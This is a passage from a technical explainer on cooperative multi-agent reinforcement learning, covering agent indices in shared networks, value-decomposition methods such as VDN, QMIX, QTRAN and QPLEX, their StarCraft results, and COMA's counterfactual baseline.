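Sunehag and colleagues define the property precisely. A joint policy is agent invariant if, for every reordering $p$ of the agents,

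$$\pi(p(\boldsymbol{\tau})) = p(\pi(\boldsymbol{\tau})).$$

If two agents sharing a network without an index swapped histories, they would also swap action probabilities. With an index, the policy is only conditionally invariant, so the agents would have to swap both their histories and their indices to swap action probabilities.

Agents that share a recurrent network can act differently on the same observation when their recurrent states differ, as in the light-switch riddle. In the strategy that the three prisoners learned, from the third day onward the switch is on if two prisoners have visited the room and off if only one has. A prisoner who finds it on should announce that everyone has visited if this is his first visit, but not if he has been there before. The network also had an agent index, but this decision only requires each prisoner to remember his own visits.

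Random choices can also make agents behave differently. Suppose two agents start with identical observations and the network receives each agent's last action as an input. If random exploration makes one go left and the other right, their histories differ from then on. This doesn't help a value-based team after training, because exploration is switched off and both agents pick the same highest-valued action. If the situation stays symmetrical, they keep choosing the same actions and can't solve some simple games.

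### What the index does inside the network

An index allows two agents with the same history to act differently. Let $o$ be the agent's observation, written as a vector, and let $e_i$ be the one-hot vector for agent $i$. The first layer multiplies the combined input by a weight matrix $W$, whose columns split into $W_o$ for the observation and $W_e$ for the index. Since $e_i$ has a single 1, the product $W_e e_i$ is simply column $i$ of $W_e$, written $w_i$:

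$$W\begin{bmatrix} o \\ e_i \end{bmatrix} + b = W_o\, o + W_e\, e_i + b = W_o\, o + (w_i + b).$$

So the index changes only the first layer's bias. Because all the agents use the same $W_o$, each unit in that layer detects the same pattern in every agent's observation. The index changes how strongly the pattern must be present to activate the unit.

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar sum into their network. A lookup table turns the agent's index into a vector of 128 numbers, which the network adds to the vectors for the observation, the last action and the incoming message.

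If the network has only one layer, giving each agent a different bias limits how differently the agents can act. Suppose each agent sees a light, with $o = 1$ for on and $o = 0$ for off. Agent 1 should go right when the light is on and left when it is off, and agent 2 should do the opposite. The network's score for right minus its score for left is $ao + c_i$, where only $c_i$ depends on the agent. When the light comes on, this difference must rise for agent 1 and fall for agent 2, so no weights can work, because $a$ would have to be both positive and negative.

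A hidden layer removes the problem. Its units can apply the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$, so that a large enough negative bias turns a unit off. Three units are enough here:

- $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(o)$ for agent 1 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(o - 1) = 0$ for agent 2.
- $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(o - 1) = 0$ for agent 1 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(o)$ for agent 2.
- $h_3 = 0$ for agent 1 and $1$ for agent 2.

The output $2h_1 - 2h_2 + 2h_3 - 1$ equals $2o - 1$ for agent 1 and $1 - 2o$ for agent 2, as required. In a larger network, the index can likewise turn off every unit except a group reserved for one agent, as long as the observations are bounded, so one wide layer acts as several narrow ones. A shared network with an index can therefore represent very different policies if it has enough units.

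### Terry and colleagues' theorems

The existence proof by Terry and colleagues contradicts researchers' long-held assumption that parameter sharing is only for agents that are alike. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) states that sharing policy parameters requires homogeneous capabilities, and the abstract of the more recent *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* still says that parameter sharing confines methods to homogeneous agents.

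Their proof starts with agents whose observation sets are disjoint. (The printed lemma only requires the sets to be unequal, but the proof needs them to be disjoint.) Each observation $z$ then belongs to exactly one agent $i$. Given any separate policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, a single policy can look up which agent $z$ belongs to and use that agent's probabilities, assigning zero probability to any action that agent doesn't have.

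If the observation sets do overlap, adding the index separates them. Agent $i$ receives $(z, i)$ instead of $z$, the game is otherwise unchanged, and the single policy is

$$\pi\big(u \mid (z, i)\big) = \pi_i(u \mid z).$$

If the separate policies are optimal, so is this one.

The theorem treats a policy as an arbitrary function, so it doesn't guarantee that a network of a given size can represent it. It is stated for single observations, but the same argument works for histories. Less obviously, it assumes that each agent has an optimal policy of its own, whereas in a team, what is optimal for one agent depends on the others. In the left-or-right matching game, combining one agent's policy from the left-left solution with the other's from the right-right solution gives a team that never matches. All the $\pi_i$ therefore have to come from the same optimal joint policy.

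The same proof covers padded observations, but padding can make different observations identical. Suppose one agent observes two numbers and another observes three. Padding the first agent's observation $(1, 0)$ with a zero gives $(1, 0, 0)$, which the second agent could also observe. The policy then needs an index, even though the original observations already distinguished the agents.

In the proof for padded actions, the outputs that an agent ignores have zero probability. A trained network might assign them a total of 0.2, leaving 0.8 for the actions the agent can take, unless a mask rescales the probabilities.

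### Marking agents in images

A one-hot vector is easy to attach to a list of features, but less so to an image. Terry and colleagues compared four ways of marking an image with the agent's type, plus a control that left it unchanged:

- Binary adds channels that are entirely black or entirely white.
- Geometric adds a checkered pattern as an extra channel.
- Inversion adds an inverted copy of the image for some types of agents, and a plain copy for the others.
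- Inversion with replacement uses the inverted image instead of the original.

The binary scheme is close to a one-hot index, since a constant channel also shifts the first layer's biases (except near the edges of the image). Inverting the image shifts the biases too, but it also flips the sign of the first layer's response to the image. If $c$ is the brightest possible image, the layer computes $W(c - o) + b = -Wo + (Wc + b)$.

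They trained shared PPO policies on five games, using an automated search to choose the marking scheme along with the learning algorithm's settings, and then re-evaluated the ten best combinations for each game. In Prospector, where bankers and prospectors have different observations and actions, the three best combinations all used binary marking and averaged 40.1, 29.3 and 29.1. The best combination with inversion reached 12.2. The Prospector results were also their evidence that padding works in practice.

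In Entombed Cooperative, where two identical agents work together, the best combination used the geometric scheme and scored 6.3, but the next five all used unmarked images and scored between 5.3 and 5.8. In Pong, the top four combinations all used inversion and scored between −20.3 and −18.5. The worst possible score is −21, so those agents had learned very little.

Terry and colleagues recommend the inversion schemes as a starting point because these performed adequately across all the games. The evidence is weak, because the tables list only the best configurations from a search that varied many settings at once. Terry and colleagues also found a bug that could delay observations by one frame, but did not rerun the experiments. Marking an agent's type doesn't meet the condition of their theorem when a team has several agents of one type. Two bankers with the same observation, for example,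 would still have to follow the same policy.

### Why an indexed network can fail to learn different policies

The bias formula suggests one reason why training may not find the policies that an indexed network can represent. Suppose two agents have the same observation $o$ but need opposite actions, and let $\delta$ be the change that agent 1 needs in the first layer's output before the ReLU. Agent 2 needs $-\delta$. Their gradients for the first layer are:

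| Weights | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation weights $W_o$ | $\delta o^\top$ | $-\delta o^\top$ | 0 |
| Bias $b$ | $\delta$ | $-\delta$ | 0 |
| Agent 1's index weights $w_1$ | $\delta$ | 0 | $\delta$ |
| Agent 2's index weights $w_2$ | 0 | $-\delta$ | $-\delta$ |

Only the index weights change. A step of size $\eta$ moves the layer's output for agent 1 by $\eta\delta$. In a separate network, the observation weights and the bias would both change, moving the output by $\eta\delta(\|o\|^2 + 1)$. If 16 of the 80 inputs are 1 and the rest are 0, the separate network's output moves 17 times as far. Optimisers that rescale each weight's step will change that ratio, but the agents' gradients for the shared weights still point in opposite directions, and this conflict can also occur in later layers.

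*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) measured this conflict in a game where $n$ agents each choose one of $n$ actions. Each agent earns $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of agents that chose its action. The agents play ten rounds and see everyone's previous choices. An indexed network can easily represent a perfect solution that ignores the observation and maps each agent's index to a different action. But it did badly, and the cosine similarity between its agents' gradients was negative.

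Removing the observations and keeping only the index made the gradients almost perpendicular and raised the rewards for every team size tested. In a one-round version with no previous choices to observe, the indexed network also stayed close to optimal as the team grew. Combining the index with observations caused the trouble. Observations aren't needed in this game, but most tasks can't be solved without them.

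The average reward in this game equals the number of different actions chosen, divided by $n$. With 16 agents, the indexed network averaged 0.13, so the whole team was using about two actions. Separate networks averaged 0.64, or about ten actions, but agents choosing uniformly at random would also average $1 - (15/16)^{16} \approx 0.64$. At this size, the separate networks avoided bunching together, but there is no sign that they had learned to divide up the actions.

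A larger shared network doesn't seem to solve the problem. HyperMARL generates a separate set of policy weights for each agent. In a task where four agents must collect different pieces of food, Tessera and colleagues enlarged the shared networks until they matched HyperMARL's number of weights, but the shared networks still did worse than HyperMARL.

The index can also affect training stability and coordination. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained agents with one shared Q-network to reach a common goal on a grid. With an index, the agents coordinated well on small, uncrowded grids and failed on large or crowded ones. Without the index, training errors varied much less, but crowding no longer affected the success rate and the well-coordinated regime disappeared. Yamaguchi argues that removing the index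 stops each agent's environment from shifting during training. That can't be the full explanation, because every update to the shared network still changes how an agent's teammates behave.

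## VDN and QMIX: building a team value from individual values

Value decomposition networks (VDN) and QMIX train each agent's network using a team reward that depends on every agent's actions. The network for agent $a$ estimates individual values $Q_a(\tau^a, u^a)$ for that agent's own actions. Both methods combine the values of the agents' chosen actions into one team value, $Q_{tot}$, and train it against the team reward. VDN adds the individual values, while QMIX learns how to combine them.

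### Choosing a joint action one agent at a time

After training, each agent takes the action with its own highest individual value. For this to work, the agents' separate choices must together maximise the team value. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, call this condition individual-global-max (IGM):

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}} Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{u}) = \Big(\arg\max_{u^1} Q_1(\tau^1, u^1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{u^n} Q_n(\tau^n, u^n)\Big).$$

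The left side is a search over $|U|^n$ joint actions, while the right side is $n$ separate searches over $|U|$ actions each. On SMAC's map with ten Marines against eleven, each Marine has 17 action slots, so a full search would compare about two trillion joint actions. Under IGM, the agents need to compare only 170 individual values.

Training also relies on this shortcut, because the Q-learning target contains the maximum of $Q_{tot}$ over the next joint actions, and the algorithm has to find that maximum for every time step it samples from the replay buffer.

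The condition presumes that one joint action is best. Where several tie, as in the left-or-right matching game, separate choices can still mismatch.

### VDN adds the values up

VDN's team value is

$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{u}) = \sum_{a=1}^{n} Q_a(\tau^a, u^a).$$

Each agent's action affects only its own term, so the sum is highest when each agent picks the action that maximises its term, and IGM holds. Training minimises $(y - Q_{tot})^2$ with the target $y = r + \gamma \sum_a \max_{u} Q_a(\tau'^a, u)$, where the $Q_a$ values come from the target network. The loss uses only the team reward $r$, so agents don't need individual rewards.

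Every agent learns from the same error in the team value. If the chosen actions have a team value of 5 and the target is 8, the update raises the individual value of every agent's action, whether or not that action helped.

The sum also leaves the individual values partly undetermined. Adding 10 to all of agent 1's values and subtracting 10 from all of agent 2's changes neither $Q_{tot}$ nor any agent's choice of action, so an agent with high individual values hasn't necessarily contributed more than its teammates.

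Sunehag and colleagues designed VDN partly to avoid what they call the "lazy agent" problem. When they trained two agents as a single centralised learner, sometimes one learned something useful first and the other then learned to do little, because its exploration got in the first agent's way and lowered the team reward. In their two-player maze tasks, VDN did much better than both centralised and independent learning.

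If $Q_{tot}$ is a sum of individual values, agent 1 gains the same amount from switching between two actions whatever agent 2 does. But in a battle, a second Marine's shots may be worth more when they finish off an enemy that the first Marine has just damaged.

### QMIX's condition and why it is enough

QMIX replaces the sum with any function of the individual values that never decreases when one of them increases:

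$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } a.$$

VDN is the special case in which all these derivatives equal 1.

To see that the condition suffices, take any joint action and replace agent 1's action with the one that maximises $Q_1$. Its individual value rises or stays the same, so $Q_{tot}$ can't fall. Doing the same for the other agents in turn gives, with the histories left out,

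$$Q_{tot}\big(Q_1(u^1), \dots, Q_n(u^n)\big) \le Q_{tot}\big(\max Q_1, Q_2(u^2), \dots, Q_n(u^n)\big) \le \dots \le Q_{tot}\big(\max Q_1, \dots, \max Q_n\big).$$

Therefore, no joint action has a higher team value than the one the agents choose separately, though another may equal it where a derivative is zero. *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) states the condition with a strict inequality, which removes such ties unless an agent's own values tie. Neither version is necessary for IGM, and later methods exploit this.

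### Inside QMIX

Each agent has a recurrent network like the one whose weights were counted earlier. It takes the agent's current observation and last action and outputs one value per action. The values of the chosen actions, collected in a vector $q = (Q_1, \dots, Q_n)$, go into the mixing network:

$$Q_{tot} = w_2(s)^\top\, \mathrm{ELU}\big(W_1(s)\, q + b_1(s)\big) + b_2(s).$$

The hidden layer has 32 units, so with eight agents $W_1$ contains 256 weights and $w_2$ another 32, all of which must be non-negative. ELU returns $x$ for positive $x$ and $e^x - 1$ otherwise, so it always increases. Because the weights are non-negative too, the network's output can't decrease when any $Q_a$ increases. The biases need no restriction because they don't multiply any $Q_a$. With enough hidden units, such a network can approximate any monotonic function. Rashid and colleagues avoided the more common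 ReLU because it outputs zero for every negative input. The mixing network would often produce such inputs, and then no gradient would reach the agents.

Separate networks, called hypernetworks, compute the mixing network's weights and biases from the state $s$, and taking absolute values makes the weights non-negative. This allows $Q_{tot}$ to fall as a number in the state rises, as it should when, for example, an enemy has more health. If the state were an ordinary input to the mixing network, the non-negative weights would apply to it as well, and a larger number in the state could never lower $Q_{tot}$.

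The loss is again $(y - Q_{tot})^2$, now with $y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{u}'} Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}', \mathbf{u}', s'; \theta^-)$. The agents' own best actions give the maximum. If all agents share the weights $\theta$, the gradient for those weights is

$$-2\,(y - Q_{tot}) \sum_{a} \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a}\, \nabla_\theta Q_a.$$

In VDN, the derivative of the team value with respect to each agent's value is 1, so every agent's value receives the same error. QMIX can pass more of the error to some agents than to others, in proportions that vary with the state. If the derivatives are 1.5 for a Stalker in range of the enemy and 0.1 for a Zealot still walking, the Stalker's value receives 15 times as much of the error. This is a form of credit assignment, but QMIX learns the proportions only because they help it predict the return, so they need not match what each agent contributed.

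The state is available only during training, but the mixing network and the hypernetworks are also needed only then. After training, the agents keep only their own networks.

### Which parts treat the agents as alike

Both methods require a team reward because the loss has a single target, but the agents can have different actions and observations. VDN's sum and QMIX's mixing network each take one number per agent, and that number can come from a network with any inputs and any number of outputs.

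Sharing the agent network is an implementation choice. In 2018, Rashid and colleagues shared it "to speed up the learning" and added a one-hot agent index. In their longer 2020 paper, they describe a version for limited communication, in which agents only send their action values to the mixing network and receive gradients back. VDN's formula likewise allows each agent to have its own weights.

VDN's sum treats the agents' values as interchangeable. Values of 3 and 1 add up to 4 regardless of which agent has which value. QMIX's mixing network has separate weights for each agent, because each column of $W_1$ belongs to one agent. If $Q_{tot}$ were $2Q_1 + Q_2$ in some state, the values 3 and 1 would give 7 in one order and 5 in the other. QMIX can learn to treat two identical Marines alike, but nothing in the mixing network ensures it. The size of $W_1$ also limits the mixing network to one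 team size.

In its usual form, QMIX combines a shared agent network with a mixing network that distinguishes between agents. The mixing network can't make up for a missing agent index, because it combines the individual values without changing how each agent ranks its own actions.

### A two-step game that VDN gets wrong

Rashid and colleagues compared VDN and QMIX on a two-step game for two agents with actions A and B. In the first step, only agent 1's choice matters. Action A leads to state 2A, where every joint action earns the team 7. Action B leads to state 2B, where the team earns 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The best plan is for agent 1 to choose B in the first step and for both agents to choose B in the second.

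Both methods trained on completely random actions, so every joint action occurred equally often and poor exploration could not explain a failure. The discount factor was 0.99.

| Choice | True value | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 2B: A, A | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| State 2B: A, B | 1 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| State 2B: B, A | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| State 2B: B, B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |
| State 2A: any | 7 | 6.99 to 7.02 | 7.00 |
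| First step: agent 1 chooses A | 6.93 | 6.94 | 6.93 |
| First step: agent 1 chooses B | 7.92 | 6.35 or 6.36 | 7.92 |

With VDN, agent 1 chooses A and the team earns 7, while with QMIX it chooses B and the team earns 8. VDN undervalues B because it represents the team value as a sum of individual values. In state 2B, any such sum must give A, A and B, B the same combined value as A, B and B, A, but the true totals are 8 and 2. The additive values with the smallest squared error are −1.5 for A, A, 2.5 for both A, B and B, A, and 6.5 for B, B, close to what VDN learned. VDN still ranks B, B first and would earn 8 in state 2B, but it estimates the value of reaching that state at about 6.5, which is less than 7, so agent 1 chooses A.

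QMIX can fit state 2B exactly. For example, let each agent's value be 0 for A and 1 for B, and let $x$ be their sum. The function $x + 6\max(x - 1, 0)$ never decreases and equals 0, 1 and 8 for $x = 0$, 1 and 2.

Variants of the methods confirm that the nonlinearity made the difference. QMIX with a linear mixing network and VDN with an added state-dependent term each earned 7. QMIX without the state in its mixing network still earned 8, although each agent could observe the state in this game. Independent Q-learning earned 7. In state 2B, each independent learner valued action B at about 4.5, the average of 1 and 8, because its teammate was acting at random.

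The same error in the maximum appeared when Rashid and colleagues generated random payoff tables, each with a highest payoff of 10, for two to four agents. QMIX estimated that maximum much more accurately than VDN. These errors matter more in longer tasks because each estimated maximum becomes part of the target for the previous step.

### When the best action depends on a teammate's

Two units that can each draw the enemy's fire or shoot, as in the earlier example, have these total rewards:

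| | Agent 2 draws fire | Agent 2 shoots |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 draws fire | −4 | 7 |
| Agent 1 shoots | 7 | 4 |

A payoff is nonmonotonic when one agent's ranking of its actions depends on what another agent does at the same time step. For example, agent 1 should shoot if agent 2 draws fire, but draw fire if agent 2 shoots.

QMIX can't represent these payoffs. If $Q_1$ is higher for shooting than for drawing fire, switching agent 1 to shooting can't lower $Q_{tot}$, whatever agent 2 does. But the switch raises the true payoff from −4 to 7 when agent 2 draws fire and lowers it from 7 to 4 when agent 2 shoots. When all four joint actions are equally common in the data, the monotonic function with the smallest squared error assigns −4 to both agents drawing fire and 6 to everything else. Both agents then prefer to shoot, and the team earns 4 instead of the best possible 7, even though adding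 up the individual rewards gave it the right objective.

QMIX can choose the best joint action even when the payoff is nonmonotonic. Rashid and colleagues give an example in which the team earns 8 if both agents choose B, 2 if both choose A and 1 otherwise. The closest monotonic fit gives 8 when both choose B and 4/3 for each of the other three joint actions, so QMIX still finds the best joint action and its correct value.

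The restriction also applies only to simultaneous choices. If agent 1 moves forward first and agent 2 sees it, agent 2's history changes, and its individual values can change too. This may be one reason QMIX performs well in StarCraft battles, which reward cooperation but rarely depend on two units choosing correctly at the same instant.

### A disputed example

The best-known game in this debate comes from Son and colleagues. Two agents have three actions each:

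| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents should choose A, but choosing it alone brings a heavy loss. After 20,000 steps of random exploration, neither VDN's nor QMIX's agents chose A, and both teams earned 0. VDN fails because it represents the team value as a sum of individual values. With a teammate acting at random, A earns −5.33 on average and B or C earns −4, so the additive fit ranks A last.

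Son and colleagues blame QMIX's failure on the monotonicity constraint. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) uses the same game to argue that QMIX's closest fit can have the wrong best action, and states that this fit assigns −12 to all five joint actions containing A and 0 to the rest. A closer monotonic fit assigns 8 to A, A and −6 to everything else. Its squared error is $8 \times 6^2 = 288$, compared with $20^2 = 400$, and it has the correct best action. The QMIX agents that Son and colleagues trained had learned about −8 for the five joint actions with A and about 0 for the others, an error of roughly 320, so their training had apparently settled on a poorer fit than the constraint allows.

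The general argument still holds for a slightly different game, in which Wang and colleagues raise the payoffs of (B, B) and (C, C) from 0 to 6. Any monotonic function that ranks A first for both agents has an error of at least 486, while ranking A last for both reduces the error to 344. QMIX would therefore choose a payoff of 6 over one of 8 even if training found the closest fit.

### QTRAN, Weighted QMIX and QPLEX

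QTRAN learns two team values. One is a network $Q_{jt}$ that can represent any function of the joint action. The other is a plain sum of individual values, as in VDN, which the agents use to choose their actions. Two extra terms in the loss push the sum to satisfy

$$\sum_a Q_a(\tau^a, u^a) - Q_{jt}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{u}) + V(\boldsymbol{\tau}) \begin{cases} = 0 & \text{for the joint action the agents would choose,} \\ \ge 0 & \text{for all others.} \end{cases}$$

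Here $V$ is a learned correction for what the agents can't observe. In the three-action game, where $V$ is zero, the agents' values for A were 3.84 and 4.16, which add up to the correct 8.00. For A, B the sum was 6.13, although the true payoff is −12. This error is harmless because the agents only need the best joint action to have the highest sum.

Son and colleagues tested QTRAN on a task in which the team earns 1 point when predators catch prey together but loses points when one catches it alone. With four predators and a penalty of 1 or 1.5, VDN's and QMIX's agents learned to run away from the prey. QTRAN did better, but its basic version never reached a positive reward with the 1.5 penalty. On StarCraft's 3s5z, Rashid and colleagues could not get QTRAN to perform well. QTRAN enforces its conditions only through penalty terms in the loss, so training can violate them. Amato adds that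 the proofs show that values meeting these conditions satisfy IGM, but not that QTRAN can represent every function that satisfies IGM.

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixing network and changes which errors matter. In its idealised form, it minimises

$$\sum_{\mathbf{u}} w(s, \mathbf{u})\, \big(Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{u})\big)^2,$$

where $w$ is 1 for the best joint action and some smaller $\alpha$ for the others. In the harder three-action game with $\alpha = 0.1$, the smallest error with A ranked first is about 49, and with A ranked last it is at least 116, so the correct ranking wins. Rashid and colleagues prove that a small enough $\alpha$ always recovers the best joint action. The practical difficulty is that the algorithm doesn't know which joint action is best. One version therefore gives full weight to any joint action whose value $Q_{tot}$ currently underestimates.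 The targets come from a second, unrestricted value network, which evaluates the joint action that QMIX proposes. The convergence proof assumes full observability and exact optimisation.

Ordinary QMIX weights joint actions in the replay buffer by how often the agents took them, so it performs worse when agents explore a lot. When Rashid and colleagues extended the period of declining random exploration from 50,000 steps to a million on the maps 3s5z and 5m_vs_6m, Weighted QMIX clearly outperformed all the other methods. But on the corridor map, Weighted QMIX did worse than QMIX until they changed the second network's architecture.

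QPLEX changes the form of the team value. It subtracts each agent's highest value from its other values to get an advantage $A_a$, which is zero for the agent's best action and negative for any worse one. (The advantage in policy-gradient methods compares an action with the policy's average instead.) The team value is

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_a V_a(\boldsymbol{\tau}) + \sum_a \lambda_a(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{u})\, A_a(\boldsymbol{\tau}, u^a), \qquad \lambda_a > 0.$$

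If every agent takes its best action, the second sum is zero. Any agent that takes a worse one makes it negative, so IGM always holds. Because $\lambda_a$ can depend on the whole joint action, the size of the loss can vary with what the other agents do. In the original three-action game, suppose the $V_a$ add up to 8 and both agents have an advantage of 0 for A and −1 for B and C. When agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B, a weight of 20 on agent 2 gives $8 - 20 = -12$. When both play B, a weight of 4 on each agent gives $8 - 4 - 4 = 0$. QPLEX can represent these payoffs exactly, and Wang and colleagues prove that it can represent any function that satisfies IGM.

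A method that can represent the right values may still fail to learn them. *Weighted QMIX* includes a predator–prey task for eight agents with a penalty of 2 for attempting a capture alone. QMIX and QPLEX both failed on this task, while Weighted QMIX solved it faster than QTRAN did.

### What IGM still rules out

In all these methods, each agent chooses actions using values that depend only on its own history. Suppose agent 1 can see which of two doors is safe and agent 2 has to open one. Given both histories, the best action for agent 2 is clear, but its own history is the same whichever door is safe. Agent 2 therefore ranks the doors the same way in both cases, so IGM must fail in one of them. A better mixing network wouldn't help, because the cause is decentralised execution. Agent 1 would have to communicate what it sees, through a message or an action that agent 2 can observe.

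Partial observability also weakens the result for QPLEX. The proof lets the weights $\lambda_a$ depend on the joint history, but Amato points out that implementations use the state instead. Two different joint histories can end in the same state, and the weights must then be the same for both, so this form of QPLEX can no longer represent every function that satisfies IGM.

### StarCraft results on uniform and mixed teams

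The first QMIX experiments seemed to show that its richer mixing mattered most when agents differ. In 2018, Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX on three maps with only Marines and three with mixed units. VDN matched QMIX with eight Marines but fell furthest behind it on the mixed maps 3s5z and 1c3s5z, where VDN did worse than a simple script that always attacks the nearest enemy. When they removed parts of QMIX, a linear mixing network did as well as the full one on the map with three Marines, but mixed teams seemed to need both the state and the nonlinearity.

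The 2020 experiments covered 14 maps against a stronger built-in opponent. The table gives median win rates in per cent over five training runs.

| Map | Unit types in team | Independent Q-learning | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | one | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10m_vs_11m | one | 34 | 97 | 97 |
| 5m_vs_6m | one | 49 | 70 | 70 |
| 3s_vs_5z | one | 45 | 91 | 87 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | one | 7 | 21 | 58 |
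| 27m_vs_30m | one | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| 6h_vs_8z | one | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| corridor | one | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2s3z | several | 75 | 97 | 99 |
| 3s5z | several | 10 | 84 | 97 |
| 1c3s5z | several | 21 | 91 | 97 |
| bane_vs_bane | several | 99 | 94 | 85 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | several | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| MMM2 | several | 0 | 1 | 69 |

QMIX's advantage over VDN seems to have at least as much to do with hard maps as with mixed teams. Rashid and colleagues again describe the gains as considerable on tasks with heterogeneous agents, but QMIX's average lead is 13 points on the six maps with mixed teams and 11 on the eight with uniform teams. Almost all of the 13-point average comes from one map, MMM2. On 27m_vs_30m, where every unit is a Marine, QMIX leads by 49 points.

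The 2020 paper also revised the earlier explanation. The trained mixing network was almost linear at every step on 3s5z, and on 2c_vs_64zg it was noticeably nonlinear only near the end of a battle. Yet replacing it with a single linear layer hurt performance on 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2. Two linear layers with no nonlinearity between them recovered most of the loss, although they can represent the same functions as one. The extra layer made the weights easier to train, and this explains more of the improvement than the nonlinearity that decides the two-step game. Adding a state-dependent term to VDN helped, and a deeper agent network helped it a great deal on MMM2, but neither change brought it level with QMIX.

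A year later, in experiments by Yu and colleagues, QMIX won more than 80% of battles on two of the hardest maps, corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. QMIX was still restricted to monotonic functions, so that restriction can't have caused its earlier failures. Training settings probably account for much of the difference, and the version of the game may too, since win rates aren't comparable across StarCraft II versions.

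By September 2026, Amato regarded QPLEX as one of the best-performing methods with centralised training and decentralised execution, and often better than other methods that combine individual values. He described VDN mainly as a baseline and considered Weighted QMIX less widely used than QPLEX or MAPPO. He was judging the literature as a whole and did not separate teams of identical agents from mixed teams.

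## COMA: crediting one agent by varying its action alone

QMIX divides errors among the agents without measuring what each one contributed. COMA estimates an agent's contribution directly by comparing the value of the team's joint action with the values expected if that agent had acted differently while its teammates' actions stayed the same.

### Difference rewards and the default action

The comparison is older than COMA. In the early 2000s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed difference rewards, which give agent $a$ the reward

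$$D^a = r(s, \mathbf{u}) - r\big(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, c^a)\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ is the teammates' actions and $c^a is a default action, such as standing still. The second term doesn't depend on what agent $a$ did, so any change in its action that raises $D^a$ also raises the team reward by the same amount.

In state 2B of the two-step game from the last section, the team earns 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Suppose agent 1 chooses A and agent 2 chooses B. Agent 1's difference reward is $1 - 1 = 0$ with A as the default and $1 - 8 = -7$ with B as the default. If agent 1 had chosen B, they would be 7 and 0, so B is better by 7 under either default.

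The default does affect how noisy learning is. Suppose agent 1's policy has a single weight $x$ and chooses B with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, while agent 2 chooses each action half the time. If agent 1 chooses B 90% of the time, the gradient estimate from one play has a variance of 0.10 with A as the default and 1.90 with B. If it chooses B 10% of the time, these figures swap. The better default is the action the agent rarely takes, so the better default changes as the agent learns.

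Difference rewards also require knowing what reward the team would have received if one agent had taken a default action instead. A simulator can supply this by replaying the step once for each agent, but *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* points out that StarCraft doesn't allow such replays. Researchers had tried learning the reward function instead, but they still had to choose a default action.

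Wolpert and Tumer also proposed the aristocrat utility, which replaces the default action with an average over the agent's own policy. It was hard to use with value-based learning because the utility and the policy depend on each other.

### The counterfactual baseline

COMA takes the same average but applies it to a learned critic $Q(s, \mathbf{u})$, which estimates the team's expected return for a joint action. Agent $a$'s advantage is

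$$A^a(s, \mathbf{u}) = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u' \mid \tau^a)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, u')\big).$$

The sum is the counterfactual baseline. Computing it requires no default action or extra simulation, and because $Q$ estimates the whole return, COMA can credit an action whose benefit comes only later.

Suppose both agents in the example choose A and B with probability one half. The average return is then $(0 + 1 + 1 + 8)/4 = 2.5$. If agent 1 chooses A and agent 2 chooses B, the ordinary team advantage is $1 - 2.5 = -1.5$ for both. COMA separates them:

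$$A^1 = 1 - \tfrac12(1 + 8) = -3.5, \qquad A^2 = 1 - \tfrac12(0 + 1) = 0.5.$$

Agent 1 had a better action available, given that its teammate had chosen B. Agent 2 chose the best action it could, given that its teammate had chosen A.

| Joint action | Value | Team advantage | COMA, agent 1 | COMA, agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A, B | 1 | −1.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| B, A | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
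| B, B | 8 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In the second row, the team advantage makes agent 2 less likely to choose B, even though B is always the better action. Other plays correct this on average. Agent 1's gradient with respect to $x$ averages 1 under both methods, but the variance of a single estimate is 1.56 with the team advantage and 0.56 with COMA. With a fixed default action, either A or B, the variance would be 2.13.

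COMA's average isn't always the baseline with the lowest variance. When agent 1 chooses B 90% of the time, the variance is 1.51 with COMA's baseline and 0.10 with A as the default action. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training teams of language models, derives the lowest-variance baseline. It weights each return by the squared length of the gradient of the action's log-probability, which gives rare actions more influence. In this example, the best weights are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the reverse of the agent's policy. COMA's baseline is simpler to compute and doesn't require guessing which default suits the current policy.

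### Why the baseline adds nothing to the expected gradient

Write agent $a$'s baseline as $b^a(s, \mathbf{u}^{-a})$. Subtracting it changes the expected gradient by

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[b^a(s, \mathbf{u}^{-a})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi^a(u^a \mid \tau^a)\big].$$

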